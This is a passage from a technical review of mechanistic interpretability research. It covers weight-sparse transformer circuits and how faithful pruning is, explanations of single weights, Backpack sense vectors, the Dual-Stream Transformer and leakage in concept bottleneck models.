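Another task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is nested. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head that attends almost equally to every token so far averages the detector's output. The size of this average represents the nesting depth, which a second head turns into a yes-or-no answer. If the average is small, the second head attends to a "sink", a built-in alternative to the tokens that contributes nothing. If it is large, the head attends to the tokens and writes "nested" to the residual stream.

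An average is a poor way to count. In this simplified version, the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets |
| Flat list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one bracket (wrong) |

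Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. The long list caused an error in the complete, unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. These correct predictions are the paper's best evidence that a circuit describes the model, because the inputs had played no part in finding the circuit.

The diagram is simpler than the model, however. The six channels it shows have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also removed 11 attention channels and 48 neurons by hand, with another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two activations to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition. To check, they replaced one removed attention layer's output to the depth channel with a scaled copy of the earlier head's output. This raised the model's loss by 0.0007, while deleting the layer's output to that channel raised it by 0.004.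 So over four-fifths of that output's effect was redundant with the earlier head's, and the diagram leaves out the rest.

The depth channel also shows that a node with a clear meaning can carry more than a binary signal. When Gao and colleagues restricted every node in a circuit to one of two values, many circuits still worked. But among models with the same total number of weights, circuits from sparser models generally performed worse under this restriction. When connections are scarce, training may therefore put more information into the strength of each activation. That would be displacement from the weights into the activations, although the results were very noisy.

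### What the smaller circuits cost

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model with the same loss on general code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Most of the mixture-of-experts designs lacked a matched baseline like this. When Gao and colleagues deleted only the circuit's nodes, performance on the tasks collapsed.

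A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of equal ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and scattered nonzero weights prevent this. Some of this inefficiency comes from immature software, but Gao and colleagues expect sparse models never to be as efficient as dense ones. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits and worse predictions. Wider models improve both, but so far the team has not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

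They therefore don't propose to build leading models this way. One plan is to train sparse models up to GPT-3's level and look for patterns that dense models share. Another is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on a second task had a weaker effect.

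### A circuit for a nonsense task

All of this depends on whether pruning finds the computation the model performs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean-ablation. Causal scrubbing replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts, while mean-ablation replaces them with their average. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple English stories to look for concrete failures.

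The main result largely held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori then tried a nonsense version of the task, which no sensible model would perform. In the original, the model reads a clause such as "when Leo was at the store," and continues with "he" or "she" to match the name. In the nonsense version, the right continuation is "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the original task.

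The difference in size is some reassurance, but a 30-node circuit would normally look like a discovery. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes from 10,000, and pruning has to find only one that works. The model does represent whether a name is male or female, so pruning probably did not create that part of the circuit, but it did create a false connection from there to "is" and "when".

Pruning also produced misleading circuits for genuine tasks. In the complete model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit for pronouns, the same head attends equally to every token, because pruning removed all its query and key nodes. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value nodes are active almost only on names, so an average over all tokens picks up little else. A reader of this circuit would conclude that the head does not need to find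 the name, although in the complete model its QK circuit does this.

Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One node was negative on women's names in the pruned circuit but positive on men's names in the complete model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labels based on a pruned circuit's activations can therefore be wrong for the complete model, which is the one people would use.

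The clearest failure was on new prompts. In another of the three genuine tasks, the model reads something like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and has to continue with "him", the pronoun for the first person. Drori pruned only on prompts that named a man and a woman, where a model can take the shortcut of choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second name. This shortcut always fails when the prompt names two men or two women.

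The complete model was right on 89 per cent of the mixed prompts and 81 per cent of the same-gender ones, so it was not relying on the shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so in those runs pruning had found a rule that fitted the test but that the complete model did not use.

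### How normalisation amplifies a pruned circuit

Part of the explanation is the layer normalisation just before the output, the same kind of step that restores weak features in SoLU models. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.2 to the direction that favours the right token, for a total of 10, and normalisation divides the stream by its overall size, also 10, to give 1. Pruning keeps five of the nodes, which add up to 1, but it also removes most of what the rest of the model adds to the stream, so the stream's overall size might fall to 1 as well. The normalised total would then still be 1.

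| | Complete model | Pruned circuit | Pruned circuit, scale frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal for the right token | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalisation divides by | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Signal after normalisation | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The five nodes appear to do all the computation, although they supplied only a tenth of the signal. The measure hides the computation done by the other 45 nodes. Drori confirmed that the stream is smaller in pruned models, then froze the scale by making the pruned model divide by the numbers the complete model had used on the same text. This made the circuits much larger at any given loss.

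Freezing the normalisation scale did not reliably make circuits more faithful. In Drori's larger model, circuits found with a frozen scale did better on same-gender prompts, but in a smaller model they did worse. This surprised Drori, who suspects that the settings chosen for each experiment may have contributed. Steps other than normalisation can also amplify a weak signal. After pruning, for example, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the final scores, though they are unsure whether this is justified. In the table's last column, multiplying the scores by ten would undo the effect of freezing.

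In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) measured the same effect in vision transformers, which classify images by cutting them into patches and treating the patches as tokens. Freezing the scale reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points in circuits from a dense model, 19.2 points in circuits from a model with 70 per cent of its weights removed, and 11.3 points in circuits from a model with 90 per cent removed. The dense circuits depended most on amplification, which can distort comparisons of circuit size between dense and sparse models.

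Freezing can also make the search fail. Replacing activations with their averages sometimes makes a token's vector much larger than it was in the complete model. Dividing by the complete model's smaller scale then produces enormous values, and nine of Zhang's circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang instead divides by the larger of the complete model's scale and the current one, which prevents a pruned circuit from amplifying its signal and still shrinks oversized vectors.

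### Better tests for a circuit

Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. The experiments show that a circuit can be small and have low task loss without being trustworthy, but they give little evidence about whether weight-sparse models are easier to understand. Gao and colleagues set deleted nodes to their average, whereas Drori set them to zero throughout because that gave much smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes. Such choices matter in circuit research generally, and *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways in which deletion experiments often differ.

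A commenter on Drori's post proposes changing what happens to the nodes outside the circuit. If one node raises a word's score by 4 and another lowers it by 4, they cancel in the complete model. If pruning deletes only the second, the word's score rises by 4, and the circuit gives an answer that the model never would. With thousands of nodes to choose from, pruning can combine many such side effects to produce whatever output the task rewards.

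As a remedy, researchers could delete random subsets of the unused nodes instead of all of them at once, or let an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. If the nodes outside a circuit are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which of them are missing. This would also deal with normalisation, because the circuit would have to work when most of the model is still there and the stream has its full size. But an adversary that could choose a different subset for every input could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit, so the commenter's group makes it choose one subset for a whole batch.

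Changing the pruning task also helps. Zhang found a counterpart to the nonsense circuit in a dense vision model. Pruning to 19 per cent of the nodes could make images of one class produce the label of an unrelated class, with 92.9 per cent accuracy on new images. When the labels were random, accuracy stayed near chance. Pruning can evidently attach new outputs to categories the model already represents, but it can't create a rule from nothing. Zhang therefore rewards circuits for reproducing the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than for giving correct answers. This would rule out the nonsense circuit for pronouns, but not the shortcut for "him" and "her", which agrees with the model on most of the prompts used for pruning. Distinguishing that shortcut from the model requires more varied prompts.

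Drori suggests repeating the circuit-size comparison using a pruning method that passes this kind of test. Until someone does, the 16-fold figure reflects the smallest circuits that pruning can find, which may be much smaller than the computation the model uses.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove a single weight from an unpruned model and find the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short descriptions of what these places have in common, each a small program that can be run on any text. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse model matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

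To test a description, they remove the weight everywhere except where the description applies. If L₀ is the normal loss, L₁ the loss without the weight and L_f the loss with the weight restored only in those places, the description's recovery is

1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Suppose the loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight in the described places lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. They also restore the weight only in the other places, which should achieve little. If the loss is then 2.008, recovery is 0.2. A description passes if it applies to no more than half of all tokens and recovery is at least 0.75 in the described places and at most 0.25 in the others.

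| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample of text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most reliable because a description can pass on one sample by luck. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These ranges correspond to the single-sample results. The newer abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches neither column.

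The advantage of sparse models seems real. Drori's two models have the same architecture, and the four models stayed in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points. Weights in sparse models also passed more often than weights with similar effects in dense models. Part of the overall difference might still arise because individual weights matter less in dense models, and very small effects are hard to measure.

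Removing one weight at a time avoids the worst problems of pruning, because the residual stream keeps nearly its normal size and the effects of many deletions don't combine. The method also covers all kinds of text, whereas a circuit covers one task. In one case, it gave more detail than a neuron's simple label: a neuron in the OpenAI model responds mainly to numbers, but its nine input weights got separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

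However, it provides less than a circuit does, because a description specifies when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. The programs use only a few neighbouring tokens, so they cannot express a condition such as "inside an open string", which the string-closing circuit tracks. The percentages also cover only MLP weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give an example of an attention weight that passes, but no rate for attention layers. Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled have no reliable description. Some of these probably have a simple role that the programs can't express, and the rest are unexplained.

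### Vision transformers pruned after training

Training a sparse model from scratch takes so much compute that it would be convenient to remove weights from a finished model instead. Zhang tested whether this makes an image classifier easier to interpret, and the paper's conclusion changed between versions. Zhang removed up to 90 per cent of the model's weights using Wanda, a method that targets weights that are small or that multiply small inputs, and then trained the model further to recover its accuracy.

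An earlier version of the paper concluded that pruning "redistributes computation". After 70 per cent of the weights were removed, the circuit for recognising a class of image had 2.5 times fewer edges but used 41.6 per cent of the nodes, up from 29.0 per cent. Zhang inferred that the computation for each class had spread over more of the model. The drop in edges is unsurprising, since the model had lost most of its weights. More than half of the increase in nodes had already appeared when only 10 per cent of the weights were removed, which suggests that something other than sparsity was responsible.

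The current version, from November 2026, no longer supports that inference. It adds a control, a dense model given the same further training without pruning. This training alone caused many of the changes that had looked like effects of sparsity. For instance, a sparse autoencoder explained 99.3 per cent of the variance in the last layer of the original model, 94.1 per cent in the model with 70 per cent of its weights removed, and 96.1 per cent in the control, so most of the decline came from the further training.

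Zhang also changed the procedure for finding circuits. It now limits normalisation as described above, rewards agreement with the model's own decisions and compares circuits that are equally faithful. With these changes, the dense model's circuits used 15.1 per cent of the nodes on a sample of 20 classes. Removing 70 per cent of the weights added 0.7 percentage points to this, and removing 90 per cent added 1.5. The order of the training images had also affected the measured circuit size. When all the images of a class came first, the model with 90 per cent of its weights removed had seemed to need circuits 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense model's.

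In a separate test, Zhang looked for spreading directly by training classifiers to recognise each class from only a few neurons. At 70 per cent sparsity, classifiers using eight neurons did about as well as in the control. At 90 per cent, they did somewhat worse in the early layers, so some information there was lost or spread more thinly.

The circuits are thus neither smaller nor much larger than before, and there is little evidence that pruning moved computation elsewhere. The weights in pruned MLP layers do divide more cleanly into groups with few links between them, but this did not lead to simpler circuits. Up to 70 per cent sparsity, the cleaner division seems to come from the positions of the zeros, because shuffling the surviving weights among their positions gave a similar gap at 10 and at 70 per cent.

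Zhang's circuits at least contain weights that matter. Zhang removed 70 per cent of the weights without retraining, which lowered average accuracy on the tested classes to 70 per cent. Restoring the missing weights in a class's own circuit, fewer than 4 per cent of all the weights in the model's layers, raised the average to 84 per cent. When Zhang restored equal numbers of weights either inside or outside the circuit, those inside repaired 94 per cent of the damage and those outside repaired 8 per cent. It is less certain exactly which nodes belong to a circuit, since two searches on the same model agreed on only about two-thirds of the nodes that either found.

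These findings are compatible with OpenAI's results. A model that keeps 30 per cent of its weights is 300 times as dense as one that keeps 1 in 1,000, and Zhang's models had learned dense representations before pruning. Pruning does not seem to undo that, whereas a model that is sparse for much of its training has to learn representations that work with few connections.

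## Backpack and dual-stream models: readable embeddings and separated residual streams

Weight-sparse training limits the connections between a model's parts, while other designs restrict what the model's vectors may contain. Backpack models give every word a set of fixed vectors that researchers can inspect one at a time, and the Dual-Stream Transformer divides the residual stream in two. Both still rely on unrestricted computation to determine how to combine the readable pieces.

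### Several meanings in one vector

An embedding looks like the easiest vector in a language model to interpret because it belongs to a single word, but many words have several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. They argue that an ambiguous word's vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that its separate meanings would have:

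v(tie) ≈ α₁ · v(clothing) + α₂ · v(drawn match) + α₃ · v(fastening)

Each weight is roughly the share of the word's uses that have that meaning. If "tie" refers to clothing in 60 per cent of its uses, α₁ is about 0.6.

To check this against a known answer, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words in Wikipedia, replacing every occurrence of either word with the same made-up word. Each made-up word had two "meanings" whose vectors they already knew. With ten such pairs, the learned vector of a made-up word had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sum. Real words fit less closely. Their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.76 with the closest combination of their dictionary senses, which is still far more than chance would give in 300 dimensions.

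The researchers then searched for about 2,000 shared directions from which they could build every word's vector, using at most five per word. A sparse autoencoder performs the same kind of decomposition. The five directions for "tie" corresponded to clothes, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last is an error, and such errors were common in a word's fifth direction. The method did about as well as non-native speakers of English at picking a word's true senses from 20 candidates.

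### Overlap in the embeddings of current models

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that a transformer, unlike word2vec, computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so its later layers can separate meanings that the embedding mixes together. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found that, in three language models, the vectors for different uses of an ambiguous word were most distinct in the middle layers. They partly converged again in the late layers, where the predictions differed most, so a similarity score taken there would understate the model's distinction between the uses.

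Researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how embedding matrices develop in training, according to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025). Existing studies mostly support superposition, though they disagree about how orderly it is. Some overlap is unavoidable when 50,000 tokens share a few thousand dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured the overlap between the vectors that score each token at the output, in four model families with up to 70 billion parameters. The average squared cosine fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, which gives a typical cosine of about 0.03 at a width of 1,000. Random directions would have the same average, so the measurement shows that the tokens interfere little, but it doesn't show what their directions mean.

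In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that this crowding should lead a model to build its token vectors from shared features. Their argument is about the best possible arrangement and assumes that only a few features are relevant in any one context.

In trained models, the overlap follows meaning. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, located 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, in the embeddings of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They found each scale's direction by averaging the differences between pairs of opposites. Three components captured 40 to 55 per cent of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with about 11 per cent if the scales had been independent. When they moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also rated winter as kinder. Across pairs of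 scales, these side effects grew with the cosine between their directions. In the smallest Gemma model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

In this case the directions overlap because the properties go together in language, not because the embeddings have too few dimensions to separate them, so removing the overlap would remove information. When Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the embeddings to make the main directions independent, the embeddings' agreement with human ratings fell by about 20 per cent.

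*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that a small number of directions dominate the token embeddings of several models, so the embeddings effectively use fewer dimensions than their nominal width. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), sparse autoencoders compressed GloVe vectors better than they compressed random noise, but the advantage was smaller than on artificial data made by superposing known features, so word vectors may be only partly a sum of a few separate features.

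### Fixed senses and computed weights

If one vector mixes several aspects of a word, an obvious remedy is to give the word several vectors. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give each token 16, which they call sense vectors. The model's output at position i is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ · Cₗ(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the word at position j, Cₗ(xⱼ) is its l-th sense vector, and the weight αₗᵢⱼ is never negative. A matrix then turns the sum oᵢ into scores for the next word, so each sense vector adds the same list of scores in every text, multiplied by its weight. The model does not normalise the sum before computing the scores, so it has no equivalent of the step that restores faint features in SoLU.

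A small network computes a word's sense vectors from its embedding alone. After training, researchers can store every word's sense vectors in a table of about 800,000 vectors. The weights on these vectors come from an ordinary transformer that reads the whole text so far, followed by one attention step. For each sense number, the weights over the words in the text sum to one. In attention-head terms, a Backpack is a single attention layer whose OV circuit is a lookup table and whose QK circuit contains an entire transformer.

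Suppose each word has only two senses, one for words that often follow it and one for related words. The texts "milk chocolate" and "chocolate milk" then contain the same four sense vectors:

| Sense vector | Score for "bar" | Score for "carton" | Weight in "milk chocolate" | Weight in "chocolate milk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk, following words | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| chocolate, following words | 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
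| milk, related words | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| chocolate, related words | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After "milk chocolate", "bar" scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 and "carton" scores 1, so in a choice between the two, "bar" has a 98 per cent probability. After "chocolate milk", the scores are reversed. If all the weights were equal, the model could not tell the two texts apart. From the sense vectors alone, one can work out that each candidate scores between 0 and 6, but not which scores higher. The weights have the same role as the selector in the earlier XOR example.

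### What the sense vectors contain

Hewitt and colleagues interpreted sense vectors by listing the words whose scores each one raises most. A sense number often has a similar role for many words. Sense 12 favours related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty", and sense 3 favours likely continuations, such as "cutter" for "pizza". For "science", sense 3 favours "fiction" and sense 10 favours "settled". The senses are different ways in which a word helps to predict other words, not dictionary meanings like those Arora and colleagues looked for.

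The researchers also compared the vectors with human judgments of how similar two words are. On a standard test of verb similarity, sense 14 had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the human scores, compared with 0.37 for the embeddings of GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, and 0.36 for those of a transformer trained on the same data as the Backpack. Sense 12 beat GPT-J on three of four tests. The Backpack had an advantage because the researchers could report the best of its 16 senses, whereas GPT-J has a single embedding for each word.

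These tests show that the vectors contain information about word meaning, but not that each vector has only one role. Every sense vector assigns a score to all 50,257 tokens, and a list of the top few words gives a limited view of it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. In a shorter training run, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense per word to 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64, the largest number they tried, which suggests that 16 may be too few to separate every role.

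### What a Backpack costs

The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that computes the weights. Hewitt and colleagues compared it with an ordinary transformer of 124 million parameters, so the Backpack was 37 per cent larger. They made the same comparison at two smaller sizes.

| Parameters, Backpack / transformer | Perplexity, Backpack / transformer | Grammar test, Backpack / transformer |
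|---|---|---|
| 40 million / 30 million | 31.5 / 34.4 | 75.6 / 77.8 |
| 100 million / 70 million | 23.5 / 24.5 | 76.2 / 80.4 |
| 170 million / 124 million | 20.1 / 20.2 | 76.3 / 81.9 |

At the largest size, the additional parameters barely improved perplexity on the kind of text used for training, though the Backpack did better on two other collections of text. Its deficit on the grammar test grew with size. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give some reason to expect that a Backpack with billions of parameters would fall behind. Hewitt and colleagues did not have the resources to train a larger one and say they do not know whether the design scales.

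### Editing a sense

The main benefit of fixed sense vectors is that editing one has the same kind of effect in every text. Hewitt and colleagues found that for many professions, such as "nurse" and "CEO", sense 10 favours a stereotypical pronoun. They measured bias by dividing the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so 1 means no bias. Deleting sense 10 from the profession word lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and reducing it by the best amount for each profession lowered the ratio to 2.16. In the ordinary transformer, removing a "he minus she" direction from the embedding only lowered the ratio from 7.02 to 6.72.

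Some of the bias that survives the deletion may come from the profession's other 15 senses or from the rest of the prompt. But the transformer that computes the weights still receives the word "nurse", and it could give more weight to senses of other words that favour "she" as a result. Researchers could test this by keeping the weights computed for "nurse" while substituting the sense vectors of "CEO", and then doing the reverse. Hewitt and colleagues do not report such a test.

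In another experiment, they removed the association with Apple from the sense vectors of "MacBook" and added one with HP. The model then wrote about the MacBook as an HP product, though this was only demonstrated on selected samples. They also steered the model towards 17 topics, such as sports, by increasing the weights of relevant senses. This controlled the topic at least as well as a slower method for ordinary transformers, although the unmodified transformer produced more natural text.

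### The transformer behind the weights

Hewitt and colleagues do not explain how the transformer computes its weights, and nobody appears to have done so since. They say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and they believe that no architecture is. They suggest that a sum of fixed vectors could handle negation if the transformer recognised the negation and adjusted the weights, in which case the sense table would not show how the model processes "not".

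The weights can also do more than select senses. If a text supplies at least as many independent sense vectors as the output has dimensions, the transformer could in principle use them as arbitrary building blocks, whatever each one means by itself. With 16 senses per word and 768 dimensions, 48 different words could supply enough. The weights cannot be negative, which limits this freedom, but the model can still add up many small scores that never appear in a list of top words. The measure would not detect any such computation.

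The Backpack formula necessarily displaces some computation. In an ordinary transformer, MLP layers can write new content that depends on several words. In a Backpack, words can affect one another only through the weights, so all computation that combines words has to go into determining those weights. Whether this makes the weighting transformer harder to interpret than an ordinary one of the same size is an open question. If it is about equally hard, a Backpack adds a readable table to a transformer that is opaque mostly because its computation was never explained, not because computation was moved into it.

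Follow-up work has been limited. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the same formula to Chinese characters. This is a natural extension because Hewitt and colleagues had found fragments of English words hard to interpret, and a Chinese character is more likely than a word fragment to have its own meaning.

### Two streams in place of one

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, keep the transformer's layers but divide the residual stream into two vectors, which the model adds together whenever it needs the total. The token stream t starts as the word's embedding, and only attention layers write to it. The context stream c starts at zero, and only MLP layers write to it:

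t ← t + Attention(look using t + c, copy from t)

c ← c + MLP(t + c)

Researchers can split any transformer's residual stream into these two totals, but the Dual-Stream Transformer also restricts attention to copying from the token stream. Suppose an MLP layer computes at the word "Paris" that the text is about France. In an ordinary transformer, a later attention head can copy "France" to another position. The same head in the Dual-Stream Transformer can copy only what the token stream holds at "Paris", so an MLP layer at the new position has to compute "France" again.

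The MLP's output at "Paris" can still influence other positions by changing where they attend, because queries and keys use both streams. The design simplifies the OV circuit and leaves the QK circuit as the only route by which MLP outputs can affect other positions.

In a stricter version, the token stream never changes, and attention writes to the context stream instead. Every head then copies from the original embeddings, so what it can copy from each word is fixed, much like a Backpack's sense vectors. Kerce and Fox say that attention patterns in this version directly reveal which words influence each position, but a word can also influence a position indirectly. If "not" changes the context stream at a neighbouring verb, it can change whether later words attend to the verb, even if they never attend to "not".

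### What the restrictions cost

Kerce and Fox also divide each stream into channels, one per attention head, and limit how the channels mix. With *dense* mixing, the ordinary arrangement, any entry can affect any other. With *independent* mixing, each channel has its own matrix and receives nothing from the others. *Kronecker* mixing adds whole channels together, multiplying each by a single number:

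yₖ = Σₕ Wₖₕ xₕ

With eight heads and 512 dimensions, Kronecker mixing takes 64 numbers instead of 262,144, few enough to show in a small grid. Kerce and Fox present it as more general than independent mixing, but neither is a special case of the other, because Kronecker mixing cannot rearrange the entries within a channel and independent mixing cannot pass information between channels.

| Mixing in attention (values and outputs) | Mixing in MLP layers | Loss | Reported increase |
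|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

A small percentage increase in loss is a larger percentage increase in perplexity, which rises by about 6 per cent in the second row and 22 per cent in the last. The baseline in the first row already has two streams, so that row's figure leaves out the effect of splitting the stream. In a separate experiment with Kronecker mixing, the loss was 2.58 with one stream, 2.67 with two and 2.66 with a frozen token stream. Splitting the stream therefore adds about another 3 per cent to the loss, and freezing the token stream adds nothing further.

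These figures are uncertain. Kerce and Fox report a loss of 2.84 instead of 2.48 in another experiment with what appears to be the same Kronecker configuration, and the difference is six times the increase in loss they attribute to Kronecker mixing. The models also have only about 29 million parameters, and Kerce and Fox trained them on school materials, which they acknowledge probably make a readable structure easier to learn than ordinary web text would.

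### What Kerce and Fox tested

To find out whether the streams have different functions, Kerce and Fox removed each one from a trained model. Loss rose by 36 per cent without the token stream and by 9.5 per cent without the context stream. The model depends more on the token stream, as expected, because that stream contains the words. Replacing the token stream with random word embeddings raised loss by 28 per cent. Kerce and Fox write that this was worse than removing the stream, but by their own figures it was less harmful. These tests do not identify the features in either stream, and Kerce and Fox did not try the equivalent removals in an ordinary transformer.

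Kerce and Fox also sharpened attention by multiplying its scores before the softmax. If two words have scores of 1 and 0, they receive 73 and 27 per cent of the attention, but multiplying the scores by 16 gives nearly all of it to the first. This raised loss by 16 per cent with Kronecker mixing, 20 per cent with dense mixing and 27 per cent with independent attention. They take this as evidence that the models have learned discrete algorithms that select individual words. But the dense model tolerated the change better than the independent one, so the tolerance does not come from separating the channels. The result also doesn't explain why a head selects a particular word.

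The most relevant comparison is of how often attention heads link a pronoun to the person or thing it refers to. In the model with independent attention, one head attended most strongly to the right word in 48.3 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for heads in the dense model. This suggests that isolated channels encourage heads to specialise, though the result covers only one task and the best head. Kerce and Fox do not report this test for Kronecker mixing, the design they recommend.

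Other claims rest on inspection or on the design alone. The grids of Kronecker weights show one head exchanging information with many others, and Kerce and Fox suggest that these connections let heads compensate for each other's errors when attention is sharpened. They did not test this by changing the weights, nor did they test whether individual channels are monosemantic.

The matrices that compute queries and keys stay dense in every version, and the MLP layers also stay dense in the recommended version. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that explaining why attention selects a word, and what the MLP layers then do with it, requires further analysis. Attention can no longer copy what MLP layers have computed, which is a specific reason to suspect that uninterpretable computation has moved into the QK circuit. Checking this would require analyzing queries and keys in the same way in models with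 and without the restriction, and Kerce and Fox have already trained an unrestricted model with a single stream.

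## Concept bottleneck models: named concepts that carry unnamed information

Hewitt and colleagues had to work out what a Backpack's sense vectors meant after training it, whereas designers of *concept bottleneck models* choose the meanings before training. They list concepts that already have names, train a network to predict those concepts from the input, and let a simple final layer compute the answer from the predictions alone. The final layer is easy to read, but the predictions can contain information that the concepts' names don't describe. In language models, developers also add unnamed channels beside the named concepts, because no list of concepts is long enough to predict text.

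### From an X-ray to a diagnosis

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) defines such a model as f(g(x)). The encoder g predicts concepts such as "bone spurs" from a knee X-ray x, and the final layer f turns those predictions into a score for the severity of arthritis. If f is linear, the score is a weighted sum of the predictions, so a doctor can see how much each concept contributed. A doctor who notices that the encoder missed a bone spur can correct that concept and get a new score.

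The final layer may receive *hard* concept values, which are 0 or 1, or *soft* ones, which are the encoder's probabilities. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the final layer learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, the final layer learns from the finished encoder's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce a weighted sum of the errors in the concepts and in the answer. They found that models trained in each way predicted about as well as ordinary networks.

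Independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025). But its final layer is trained only on perfect concept values, so it tends to do worse on the encoder's imperfect ones. Joint training lets concepts drift further from their human meaning, because errors in the answer also change the encoder.

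### Two knees with the same concept

Suppose severity depends on bone spurs and on how narrow the joint space is, but the list of concepts includes only bone spurs. The final layer computes 100ĉ − 94, where ĉ is the soft value for bone spurs, and classifies the case as severe if the result is positive.

| | Knee A | Knee B |
|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | present | present |
| Joint space (not a concept) | wide | narrow |
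| Correct answer | mild | severe |
| Soft value ĉ | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Score and answer from the soft value | −3, mild | 3, severe |
| Hard value | 1 | 1 |
| Score and answer from the hard value | 6, severe | 6, severe |

With soft values, the model gets both knees right. The image shows the joint space, and joint training rewards the encoder for raising ĉ slightly when the space is narrow. The concept loss barely discourages this, since the cross-entropy is 0.09 for a value of 0.91 and 0.03 for 0.97. Both values round to the correct label, so the encoder's accuracy on bone spurs is 100 per cent. This is called *leakage*. A person who reads "bone spurs, 91 per cent" would think the model was slightly uncertain about bone spurs, but the value indicates that the joint space is wide.

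Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a doctor confirms that Knee A has bone spurs and changes 0.91 to 1, the answer switches from mild, which was right, to severe.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer y beyond what the true concepts c give:

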